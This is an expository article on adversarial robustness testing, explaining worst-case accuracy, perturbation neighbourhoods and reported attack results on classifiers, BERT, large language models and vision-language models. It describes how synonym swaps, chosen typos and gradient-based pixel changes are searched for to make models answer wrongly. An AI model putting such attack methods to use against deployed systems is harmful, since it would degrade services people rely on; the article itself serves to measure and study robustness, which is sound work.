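# Adversarial perturbations as a robustness test: why perfect accuracy in a small neighbourhood is hard to reach

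## What worst-case accuracy measures

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen because it makes the model answer wrongly. Swapping a word in a film review for a synonym can be enough, as can shifting a photograph's pixels by amounts a person would not notice. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces work on such changes against spam filters to 2004. It reports that two groups independently discovered in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation, the kind of search also used to train neural networks, can find inputs that make those networks answer wrongly.

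Spammers can use adversarial perturbations to get past filters. Researchers also use them to measure robustness, since a model that handles an input correctly should also handle a trivially altered copy correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the resulting score.

The models in question are mostly classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a classifier might label a review as positive or negative, or a photograph as a cat or a truck. The right class for an input is called its correct label. To evaluate a classifier, researchers run it on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs that were not used in training. The share it classifies correctly is its standard accuracy, which many papers call "clean accuracy".

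### The neighbourhood and the correct label

Worst-case accuracy depends on a set of inputs for each test example, whereas standard accuracy depends on only one. In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia (2020) writes $N(x)$ for the neighbourhood of an input $x$, meaning the variants of $x$ that the test permits. The neighbourhood includes $x$ itself, as a change of size zero. Other authors call it the perturbation set, and Jia also uses "attack surface", a term from computer security.

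Suppose the review $x$ is "The film was a delight", with the correct label "positive". If the test allows replacing "film" with "movie" and "delight" with "joy", then $N(x)$ has four members: the original, two sentences with one swap each, and one sentence with both. Real tests define neighbourhoods using synonym lists, typing errors or limits on pixel changes, and these neighbourhoods are far larger.

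All four sentences are positive reviews. A change is label-preserving if the correct label stays the same, and the test assumes that $N(x)$ contains only changes of this kind. The scoring doesn't check this assumption, since it compares the model's answer on every variant with the label of $x$. If a careless word list allowed "delight" to be replaced with "fright", a model that answered "negative" would be marked wrong even though it had classified the new sentence correctly.

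Whether a perturbation preserves the label is separate from how small it is, though people often conflate the two. A small edit can change the label, as when adding "not" reverses a review. A large edit can also preserve it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the altered program has to keep its malicious behaviour but the size of the edit may not matter.

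### Three accuracies

Let $a(x, y; \theta)$ be 1 if a model with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) gives input $x$ the label $y$, and 0 if it gives any other label. Let $p$ be the distribution that the test examples come from. In practice the outer average $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}$ is just the average over the test set. Then:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{standard accuracy} &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\,a(x,y;\theta)\,\big] \\
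\text{random-perturbation accuracy} &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(x'\mid x)}\big[\,a(x',y;\theta)\,\big]\Big] \\
\text{worst-case accuracy} &= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\,\min_{x'\in N(x)} a(x',y;\theta)\,\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, $q(x' \mid x)$ is a rule for drawing variants of $x$ at random, for instance uniformly from $N(x)$. Jia's thesis states all three quantities as losses, where lower is better, so it has a maximum where the third line has a minimum. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is one minus loss, so the maximum loss corresponds to the minimum accuracy.

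The minimum of a list of zeros and ones is 1 only if every entry is 1, so the model gets the point for an example only if it is right on every member of the neighbourhood. The second line gives partial credit. A model that is right on 90% of an example's variants scores 0.9 on that example under the second line and 0 under the third.

Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy. The original $x$ is in $N(x)$, and a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member, so each example's third score is at most its first, and averaging over examples preserves this order. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states the same fact in terms of errors and notes that the two errors are equal when the permitted change has size zero, since $N(x)$ then contains only $x$. Worst-case accuracy also cannot exceed random-perturbation accuracy, provided that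 $q$ draws only from $N(x)$, because a minimum over a set cannot exceed any weighted average over that set.

That proviso matters because researchers who study the second quantity, usually called probabilistic robustness, are free to choose $q$. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution around the original image. Some draws from a Gaussian fall outside any small neighbourhood, so the resulting score could be higher or lower than a worst-case score over such a neighbourhood.

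Accuracy under random perturbations can be higher or lower than standard accuracy. It can be higher because a model may misclassify an original input but still classify most of its variants correctly.

Worst-case accuracy also requires answers to be correct, not just unchanged. A classifier that answers "positive" to every review never changes its output under perturbation, so it scores 50% on all three measures if the test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers count any change of answer as a successful attack. By that standard, this classifier would appear perfectly robust.

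A related trap is the attack success rate, a figure that many papers report instead. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that it equals one minus worst-case accuracy for a model with 100% standard accuracy. For other models the conversion depends on what the rate counts. If it counts only examples that the model got right before the attack, then

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \text{standard accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

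If a model has 90% standard accuracy and an attack succeeds on half of the inputs the model classifies correctly, its worst-case accuracy is 45%. Subtracting the attack's 50% success rate from 100% would wrongly give 50%.

### Five sentences, three errors

A small example shows how far apart the three numbers can be. Suppose the test set has five sentences, each with a neighbourhood of four inputs including the original, as in the film review above, for a total of twenty inputs. The model errs on three of them, none of which is an original, and $q$ picks each of the four inputs in a neighbourhood with equal probability.

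Standard accuracy is 5 out of 5. Random-perturbation accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Worst-case accuracy can't be worked out from this information, because it depends on where the errors are:

| Location of the three errors | Standard | Random-perturbation | Worst-case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three different neighbourhoods | 100% | 85% | 40% |
| Two neighbourhoods | 100% | 85% | 60% |
| One neighbourhood | 100% | 85% | 80% |

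In the top row, the model gets one variant wrong for each of three sentences, so only two of the five sentences count as correct. In the bottom row, it gets three variants of one sentence wrong, and the other four sentences count as correct. The model makes the same number of mistakes in every row, but worst-case accuracy depends on how many neighbourhoods contain a mistake, so it is lower when mistakes are spread out than when they cluster.

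The example generalises. Let every neighbourhood have $k$ members, all equally likely under $q$, and write $R$ for random-perturbation accuracy and $W$ for worst-case accuracy. Each neighbourhood that fails contains at least one error and at most $k$, which gives

$$1 - k(1 - R) \;\le\; W \;\le\; R.$$

With $k = 4$ and $R = 0.85$, the lower limit is the 40% in the table. The upper limit is 85%, but with five sentences the highest attainable score is 80%. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $R = 0.999$, the lower limit drops to zero, so a model that is right on 999 of every 1,000 variants can have a worst-case accuracy anywhere from 0% to 99.9%.

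For the same reason, random sampling is a poor way to estimate the minimum. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure, so the tester would almost certainly record a perfect result. The tester has to search for errors deliberately instead.

### What "constrained" means

Authors often describe the search as the work of an adversary. Jia calls the adversary in this kind of test constrained, because it may choose only from $N(x)$, and the tester fixes the rule for that set before the test begins. The interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, by contrast, may ask the machine anything.

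Without some such limit, the test would be meaningless. Carlini and colleagues observe that an unrestricted attacker could flip bits in the network's stored parameters, or change an image so much that it shows something else. They argue that a claim of robustness needs a stated threat model, a description of the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because otherwise either no experiment could refute the claim or any experiment could. If a model's designers claim robustness to changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute that claim.

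The neighbourhood depends only on $x$, but the adversary may use everything about the model to choose a point within it. Testers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the adversary has full knowledge of the system. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption and says the main reason for making it is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Because the choice of point can depend on the model, two models can be tested on the same neighbourhoods and fail at quite different points. A fixed list of hard inputs would be a different and easier test, because the inputs would not have been chosen to make that particular model fail.

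For a given model and a given $N(x)$, the minimum has one value, regardless of who searches for it or what they know. Knowledge of the model only makes a failing variant easier to find. The definition does not carry over unchanged to models that use randomness when they answer, because the same input can get different labels on different runs. Partly for this reason, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by worst-case accuracy, excludes such models.

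### Pixels and ε = 8/255

For images the commonest neighbourhood is the $\ell_\infty$ ball (say "ell-infinity"). It contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$N(x) = \{\,x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The limit applies to each value in the image separately. All the values can change at once, each either up or down, and there is no additional limit on the total change.

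Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale this range to between 0 and 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255. Setting $\varepsilon = 8/255$ therefore allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but can only fall to 0, where the scale ends.

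Croce and colleagues use this limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and half of it, 4/255, for the larger pictures of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Each number can take up to 17 whole-number values within the limit, so the neighbourhood of one photograph can contain on the order of $10^{3780}$ images. The formula also allows fractional values.

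The limit of eight steps, or 8/255, rests on the judgement that a change of this size should not alter what the photograph shows. Croce and colleagues give this reason, and take their limits from earlier work that chose them on that basis. For changes of less than one step, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to react, because the image format would discard the change anyway. That argument does not cover changes of eight steps, which survive storage.

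With $\varepsilon$ fixed, all three accuracies can be compared for a real network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained an image classifier of a common design on CIFAR-10 without special measures for robustness. Its standard accuracy was 94.85%. They then drew 100 random variants of each test image within 8/255. Among variants of images the network had originally classified correctly, it was right on 97.64%. Over the whole test set, random-perturbation accuracy must therefore lie between about 92.6% and 97.8%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four search procedures, accuracy was 0.0%. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report similar figures for a larger network at the same limit, with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% worst-case accuracy.

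*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes one measure between accuracy on random variants and worst-case accuracy. The model counts as correct on an example if it errs on no more than a share $\rho$, the tolerance, of the random variants. Zhang and colleagues also scored their ordinary network this way, again counting only images it had classified correctly. It passed on 95.0% of them at a tolerance of 10%, and on 89.8% at 1%. So for about nine in ten of these images, the network was right on at least 99 of the 100 random variants, and AutoAttack still found an error in the neighbourhood.

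## Synonym, typo and pixel perturbations, and how far ordinary models fall

Brightness is measured on a numerical scale, so a tester can define a small change to a photograph by choosing one number, $\varepsilon$. Words have no such scale, so the tester has to write rules for which replacements or misspellings count as small. Two reasonable sets of rules can give neighbourhoods that differ in size by a factor of $10^{90}$.

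### Synonym swaps

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace words with near-synonyms in two datasets, IMDB and SNLI. IMDB contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, the attacker may change only the second sentence.

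Their rules adapt a set that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. For each position $i$ in a text $x$, the rules produce a list $S(x,i)$ of allowed words, which always includes the original word.

The candidates come from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts, so Jia and colleagues use "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. A word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours in this space, excluding any beyond a fixed distance.

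A language model, which estimates how probable a stretch of text is, then filters out candidates that don't fit the context. It scores a window of six words on either side of the position, with the original word and with the candidate $w$. The candidate stays on the list if

$$\log P(x_{i-6},\dots,w,\dots,x_{i+6}) \;\ge\; \log P(x_{i-6},\dots,x_i,\dots,x_{i+6}) - 5.$$

With natural logarithms, this means that a swap may make the passage up to about 150 times less probable.

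Jia and colleagues compute all these lists from the original text and allow one replacement per position. In the 2018 version, the attacker made one swap at a time and looked up new candidates in the altered text, so the same word could change repeatedly and its meaning could drift. In a side experiment in the 2019 paper, the researchers linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, without the language-model filter, and followed the links. A single group of 19,122 words contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a chain of near-synonyms can lead from praise to its opposite.

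The rules put no limit on how many words change at once. The neighbourhood contains every combination of allowed words:

$$N(x) = S(x,1)\times S(x,2)\times\dots\times S(x,L), \qquad |N(x)| = \prod_{i=1}^{L} |S(x,i)|,$$

where $L$ is the number of words. The assumption is that if "movies" can stand in for "films" and "delivered" for "made", a good model should also cope with both swaps together. The language model checks each swap with the rest of the text in its original form, so nothing in the procedure checks the combination, and whether it always keeps the correct label is a separate question.

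The list sizes multiply, so the neighbourhood grows very quickly with the length of the text. If a sentence has twenty replaceable words with five alternatives each, there are six options at each position, including the original word, which gives $6^{20}$, or about $3.7\times10^{15}$, sentences. For IMDB reviews, which are longer, Jia and colleagues report a median of $10^{31}$ variants and a maximum of $10^{271}$. No position has more than nine options, so a review with $10^{31}$ variants must have at least 33 replaceable words.

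### Typos

Typo rules usually start from edit distance, the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a character, and many versions also count swapping two adjacent characters as one edit.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) let an attacker make one or two edits per sentence. The attacker may swap two adjacent letters, drop or add a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The first and last letters of a word must stay in place, because psycholinguistic studies suggest people can still read words whose inner letters are out of order. The attacker may not edit words of fewer than four letters or stopwords (very common words such as "the").

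Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, keep the rule about first and last letters but allow one edit in every word, including short words. A replacement can be any letter, not just one from a nearby key. For example, "the movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable".

The size of this neighbourhood is easy to work out. Take a word with $m$ inner letters, no two adjacent ones alike. The attacker can:

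- leave it alone (1 way)
- delete an inner letter ($m$ ways)
- replace an inner letter with one of 25 others ($25m$ ways)
- swap two adjacent inner letters ($m-1$ ways)
- insert a letter ($25m+26$ ways: 26 letters in each of $m+1$ gaps, minus $m$ duplicates, since doubling a letter gives the same string whether the copy goes before or after it).

A word with $m$ inner letters has $52m+26$ forms in total. "The" and "was" have one inner letter and 78 forms each, "movie" has three and 182 forms, and "miserable" has seven and 390 forms. Multiplying the four totals gives 431,842,320 versions of a four-word sentence, the figure Jones and colleagues report.

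They also counted variants for SST-2, a standard set of short passages from film reviews. An example has 5 million variants on average if the attacker may edit at most two words, and $10^{97}$ if the attacker may edit every word.

### Pixels

Jia and colleagues point out that the $\ell_\infty$ ball works like the synonym rule, since both allow every position to change a little at the same time. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that gave the count of $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$.

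The neighbourhood is still enormous at a smaller $\varepsilon$. At 4/255, each value has up to nine levels, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ images. At 1/255, each has up to three, which gives up to about $10^{1466}$. The number of values in the image matters more than $\varepsilon$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for newer vision models, has 150,528 values, and its neighbourhood at 2/255 can contain about $10^{105{,}215}$ images.

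The useful range of $\varepsilon$ also has an upper limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) includes tests with $\varepsilon$ from 128/255 to 255/255. At 128/255, the neighbourhood of every photograph contains a plain grey rectangle, since no pixel value is more than 128 steps from mid-grey. A model's failure to identify the photograph's subject from that rectangle is not a useful measure of its robustness.

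### What searches found in ordinary models

Most well-known results for text are from 2019 and 2020 and concern models much smaller than today's. Pruthi and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after training it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One typo per sentence, chosen by search, reduced its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two reduced it to 24.6%.

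The one-typo figure is exact for this neighbourhood, because the researchers tried the permitted edits until one changed the model's answer or none were left. For two typos, they kept only the most damaging single edit and then tried every possible second edit. Another pair might do more harm, so the true worst-case accuracy could be below 24.6%. Both figures are below the roughly 50% that a classifier would get by always answering "positive".

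Swapping two letters reduced BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, while adding a letter reduced it to 46.2%, close to the result for all four types of edit together. A simpler model that treats each word as a unit started lower, at 79.2%, but was still 58.6% accurate with one typo. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of different inputs an attacker can create. The word-level model replaces most misspellings with the same "unknown word" marker, so dozens of typos in "beautiful" become the same input. BERT splits words into pieces, so nearly every misspelling gives the attacker a different sequence to try.

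Their remedy was a typo corrector, a separate network that predicts the intended words before BERT classifies the sentence. In the best version, the corrector replaces any word it doesn't recognise with the neutral word "a", which again reduces the number of different inputs. Accuracy recovered to 75.0% with one typo and 68.0% with two, and standard accuracy fell slightly, to 88.3%.

The typo corrector restored less accuracy when the attacker could edit every word. Jones and colleagues tested BERT on six text-classification tasks, and average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 6.6% for ordinary BERT and from 78.2% to 35.3% for BERT with the corrector. Their search tried only a tiny fraction of the permitted variants, so a more thorough one would probably have lowered the corrected model's accuracy further.

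Synonym swaps did similar damage. Jia and colleagues trained three kinds of network on IMDB and attacked them on 1,000 test reviews with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them. Accuracy under attack was 9.6% for a network that averages the word vectors of a review, 7.9% for a convolutional network (CNN) and 6.9% for a recurrent one (LSTM). Without the attack, the CNN's accuracy was 89%. The abstract of Jia's thesis gives accuracy under attack as 10%, which fits the word-averaging network, but the abstract in the paper's publication record gives 12%, which matches none of the three.

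Changing one word was sometimes enough to cause an error. The CNN correctly classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found". In another review, the attack changed 15 words, including "looked very cheesy" to "seemed supremely dorky". In 92% of the failures, the CNN had given the correct class a probability above 70% on the original review, so most were not borderline cases.

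RobustBench ranks an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common image network, last among its 99 CIFAR-10 entries for perturbations of up to 8/255. The network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0%, the same drop that Salvatore and colleagues report.

The remaining few percent in the text experiments may reflect weaker attacks rather than sturdier models. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can use gradients to find which way to change each one. Jones and colleagues note that this method doesn't carry over to BERT, because a typo can change the number of pieces a word splits into. Text attackers had to rely on cruder searches, which may have missed errors.

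### Why adding variants to the training data doesn't cover the neighbourhood

Data augmentation, an obvious response, adds altered copies of the training examples to the training set with their original labels, but these copies can only be a tiny sample of the possible variants. The sentence with twenty replaceable words is a single training example with $3.7\times10^{15}$ variants, and a computer that processed a million sentences a second would need about 116 years to go through them once. Jia and colleagues added four random variants per review, from neighbourhoods with a median size of $10^{31}$.

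Random draws also miss some kinds of variant almost entirely, such as those that replace only one word. If every sentence in the twenty-word neighbourhood is equally likely, each word has a five in six chance of changing, so a typical draw replaces about 17 words. Only 100 variants replace exactly one word, and a search can try them all in moments.

This doesn't prove that augmentation must fail. A classifier trains on a minute share of all possible film reviews and still does well on new ones, so it might also generalise from a few altered copies to the rest of the neighbourhood. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the results are mixed:

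| Model and data | Permitted changes | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Under search, ordinary training | Under search, with augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, film-review sentences (Pruthi and colleagues) | One typo | 90.3% | 45.8% | 41.0% |
| BERT, film-review sentences (Pruthi and colleagues) | Two typos | 90.3% | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| BERT, SST-2 (Jones and colleagues) | One typo in every word | 93.8% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
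| CNN, IMDB (Jia and colleagues) | Synonyms for any number of words | 89% | 7.9% | 35.2% |
| Word-averaging network, IMDB (Jia and colleagues) | Synonyms for any number of words | not given | 9.6% | 34.6% |
| Word-summing network, SNLI (Jia and colleagues) | Synonyms in the second sentence | 83% | 40.5% | 68.5% |

Augmentation improved robustness to synonym swaps a good deal on SNLI, where the attacker works with one sentence. It helped less on IMDB, as one would expect, because a review can run to hundreds of words and so allows many more combinations of swaps. Jia and colleagues used up to 64 variants of each IMDB review and still could not reach high accuracy under attack.

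The size of the neighbourhood explains why augmentation can't guarantee anything, but it is not the only reason augmentation falls short. The one-typo neighbourhood is small enough to search exhaustively, yet augmentation made BERT slightly worse. Pruthi and colleagues observed that their models learned to handle the altered training sentences but did not generalise to typos in words that were new at test time.

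### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on how large language models handle typos uses random typos, so it estimates accuracy under random perturbations. Its numbers are therefore not comparable with BERT's 45.8%.

In the most detailed of these studies, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages, on tasks including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation. Their program adds typos that imitate human ones. It is more likely to alter longer words, takes wrong letters from neighbouring keys, and swaps two adjacent letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It leaves numbers unchanged so that a typo can't alter the arithmetic in a question.

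With typos in 10% of the words, the average scores of the instruction-tuned models (those with extra training to follow requests) fell by between 3.7% and 9.9% of their original value. The effect was smaller in English for some models. Averaged over tasks, the Gemma models' English scores rose from 56.4 to 57.5, while Qwen's fell from 62.3 to 58.8 and OLMo's from 57.5 to 55.8. A 50-word question would contain five typos, so these models lost a few percent to five random typos, whereas BERT had lost half its accuracy to one chosen typo. The models and tasks differ, so some of that gap may be real progress. But for neighbourhoods of this size, accuracy under random perturbations is a very loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so the new figures don't show how the models would do against a search for the most damaging typos.

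Scores also depended on how the random typos were generated. Zhao and colleagues compared their human-like typos with those from a cruder program that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard layout. On grade-school maths problems with typos in 70% of the words, one Gemma model scored 38.8 with the human-like typos and 12.0 with the crude ones. They suggest that models perform better on realistic typos because their training text already contains many.

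*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 with typos at a rate of 0.1. The typos again appear to be random rather than chosen by a search for the most damaging ones. Keyboard errors lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points depending on the task, and letter swaps lowered it by 18 points on grade-school maths. GPT-5.4 in its standard mode averaged 90.8% on unmodified questions and lost 9.3 points with keyboard errors. It lost 14.7 points in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at greater length before answering.

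The paper's explanation is that typos change how the text is split into tokens, and that longer reasoning carries an early misreading forward instead of correcting it. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The GPT-4o results come from 100 questions per task, so each figure has a sampling error of several percentage points. Thinking mode is meant to help with reasoning, yet it did no better than standard mode even on the unmodified questions, so something else in the set-up may have lowered its scores.

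Small models sometimes look steadier than large ones, possibly because they have little accuracy to lose. *LANTERN* (2026) applies character noise to open models without searching for the worst case. In its tests, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 stayed close to its original score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, even at 50% perturbation. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a model of this size may already score close to chance on an exam where most questions have ten options.

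Some papers run search-based attacks on the text input of newer models, but they often measure something other than worst-case accuracy. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) searches for synonym swaps and typos that shift the stated confidence of Meta's Llama 3 8B. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) replaces words to attack several text classifiers, including one based on Llama 3 with 92% standard accuracy. It focuses mainly on how many model queries the search needs. A common greedy method queries the model once for every word in the text before making its first replacement, which takes a lot of compute when texts are long and models are large.

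### Vision-language models

For models that answer questions about pictures, the recent evidence does come from searches, and it resembles the CIFAR-10 result. Researchers usually test LLaVA, an open model that connects a language model to CLIP, an image encoder OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) attacked LLaVA 1.5 on six image captioning and question answering datasets, using 1,000 samples from each. It limited perturbations to 2/255 and 4/255, a quarter and a half of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. LLaVA scored highest on unmodified images with the ordinary CLIP encoder, but that version was, in the paper's words, "completely vulnerable" to the attack.

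Encoders trained to resist such changes do better, though the gain depends heavily on how large a change is allowed. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one of them, FARE, in a version trained for changes of up to 2/255, classifies 70.6% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 44.6% under a search for adversarial changes of up to 2/255, and to 18.6% when the limit is 4/255.

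LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also uses LLaVA, with perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255. One practical reason to test open models is that a gradient search needs the model's parameters, which OpenAI does not publish for GPT-4o or GPT-5.4.

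## Why attack success is surprising when each perturbed input looks easy

Nothing in these attacks makes a sentence or a photograph hard for a person. Someone who looked through the altered photographs one at a time would name the subject of each without effort, and might reasonably expect a good classifier to do the same. That expectation rests on an argument:

1. A person finds every permitted variant of an input easy.
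2. The model does about as well as a person on the originals, and it is right on nearly all variants drawn at random.
3. So the model should be right on all the variants.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because step 2 is about an average and step 3 is about a minimum. When there are many variants, a model can classify nearly all of them correctly and still get some wrong.

Suppose a model errs on one variant in a million, each neighbourhood has ten million variants, and errors occur independently of each other. The chance that a neighbourhood contains no error is

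$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.000045.$$

At least one error is almost certain, so the model would score about 0.005% on worst-case accuracy.

The assumption that errors are independent is only an illustration. A trained classifier normally gives each input a fixed answer, and two variants that share most of their words or pixels tend to get the same one. Errors therefore cluster, and clustered errors affect fewer neighbourhoods than scattered ones, as in the five-sentence example. Explaining why ordinary models still score so low requires knowing where their errors are, and for images some simple geometry helps a lot.

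### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. Take $d$ input values and suppose that every weight is either $+1$ or $-1$. An attacker who may change each value by up to $\varepsilon$ raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others. Every change then pushes the total the same way. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel:

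$$
\text{chosen signs: shift} = \varepsilon d, \qquad \text{random signs: typical shift} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.
$$

Chosen signs shift the score $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as random signs typically do. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this ratio is about 55. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, chosen signs shift the score by about 96, while random signs typically shift it by about 1.7.

Random signs almost never line up by luck. Only about one random draw in 70 million produces even a tenth of the maximum shift. An attacker can produce a shift that large by changing each value by 0.8/255, less than one step of brightness.

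Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 for weights of any size. If the average magnitude of a weight is $m$, the chosen shift is $\varepsilon m d$, so it grows with the number of pixels $d$ even though the limit on each pixel, $\varepsilon$, stays the same. They tested this on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The images are almost purely black and white, so people can still read the digits after each pixel is changed by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

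Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, are close to it because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. If that is right, an attacker can treat the network as linear near a given image, work out which way to change each pixel, and change them all at once. One such step per image made a neural network trained on MNIST misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

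They also trained networks on digits with random noise. One version randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel, and the other drew each pixel's change uniformly from between -0.25 and 0.25. Under the same attack, the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise made almost no difference. This is expected from the arithmetic, because random changes mostly cancel and so rarely move an image in the direction that causes errors.

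*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the classifier's boundary (the surface where its answer changes) lies close to the data, however many dimensions the images have. It therefore rejects the number of pixels as the explanation. The paper first considers images described by only two numbers, where infinitely many straight lines separate the two classes equally well, and asks whether all these lines are equally robust.

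If every pixel carries a little evidence for the correct class, the score of the original image also grows in proportion to $d$, so shifting the score by $\varepsilon d$ matters no more in a large image than in a small one. For a linear classifier with score $w^\top x$, the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length $|w^\top x| / \lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, therefore says that small adversarial perturbations exist when the score is much smaller than $\lVert w \rVert$. It also requires the model's boundary to be nearer to the input than the true boundary is, since a change that crosses both alters the correct answer.

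The two views are compatible, I think it is fair to say, once one separates two questions.

A small change can cause an error only if the decision boundary is close enough to the input. A chosen change is more effective than a random one of the same size, by an amount that depends on the number of pixels. Expecting attacks to fail because each perturbed input looks easy ignores this difference.

### How close the nearest error is

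Accuracy on noisy images gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) derive this estimate for a flat boundary in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value, and the boundary lies at Euclidean distance $r$ from the original image. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

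Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. However many pixels there are, that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The image crosses when this number exceeds $r$, so the error rate $\mu$ and the distance determine each other:

$$\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$.

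With an error rate of 0.1%, the nearest error is $3.09\sigma$ away. The noise has a component for each of the image's $d$ pixel values, so its typical length is much greater: $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about $55\sigma$ for a CIFAR-10 image. The classifier therefore gets 999 of every 1,000 noisy copies right, even though the nearest error is about 18 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

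Lowering the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical length of the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 55σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 55σ |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 55σ |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 55σ |

To push the nearest error out to $55\sigma$, the error rate would have to fall to about one in $10^{669}$. Everyday intuition comes from three dimensions, where the typical length of the noise is only $1.7\sigma$, so a classifier with a 1% error rate has its nearest error further away than a typical noisy copy.

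If $\sigma$ is 0.1, or about 25 steps of brightness, and all the weights have the same magnitude, then at a 0.1% error rate an attacker can reach the boundary by changing each pixel value by 1.4 steps. The usual CIFAR-10 limit allows changes of up to eight steps.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then ran a gradient search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The formula was least accurate for a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses the worst variants an attack can find during training. That network's errors were further away than predicted.

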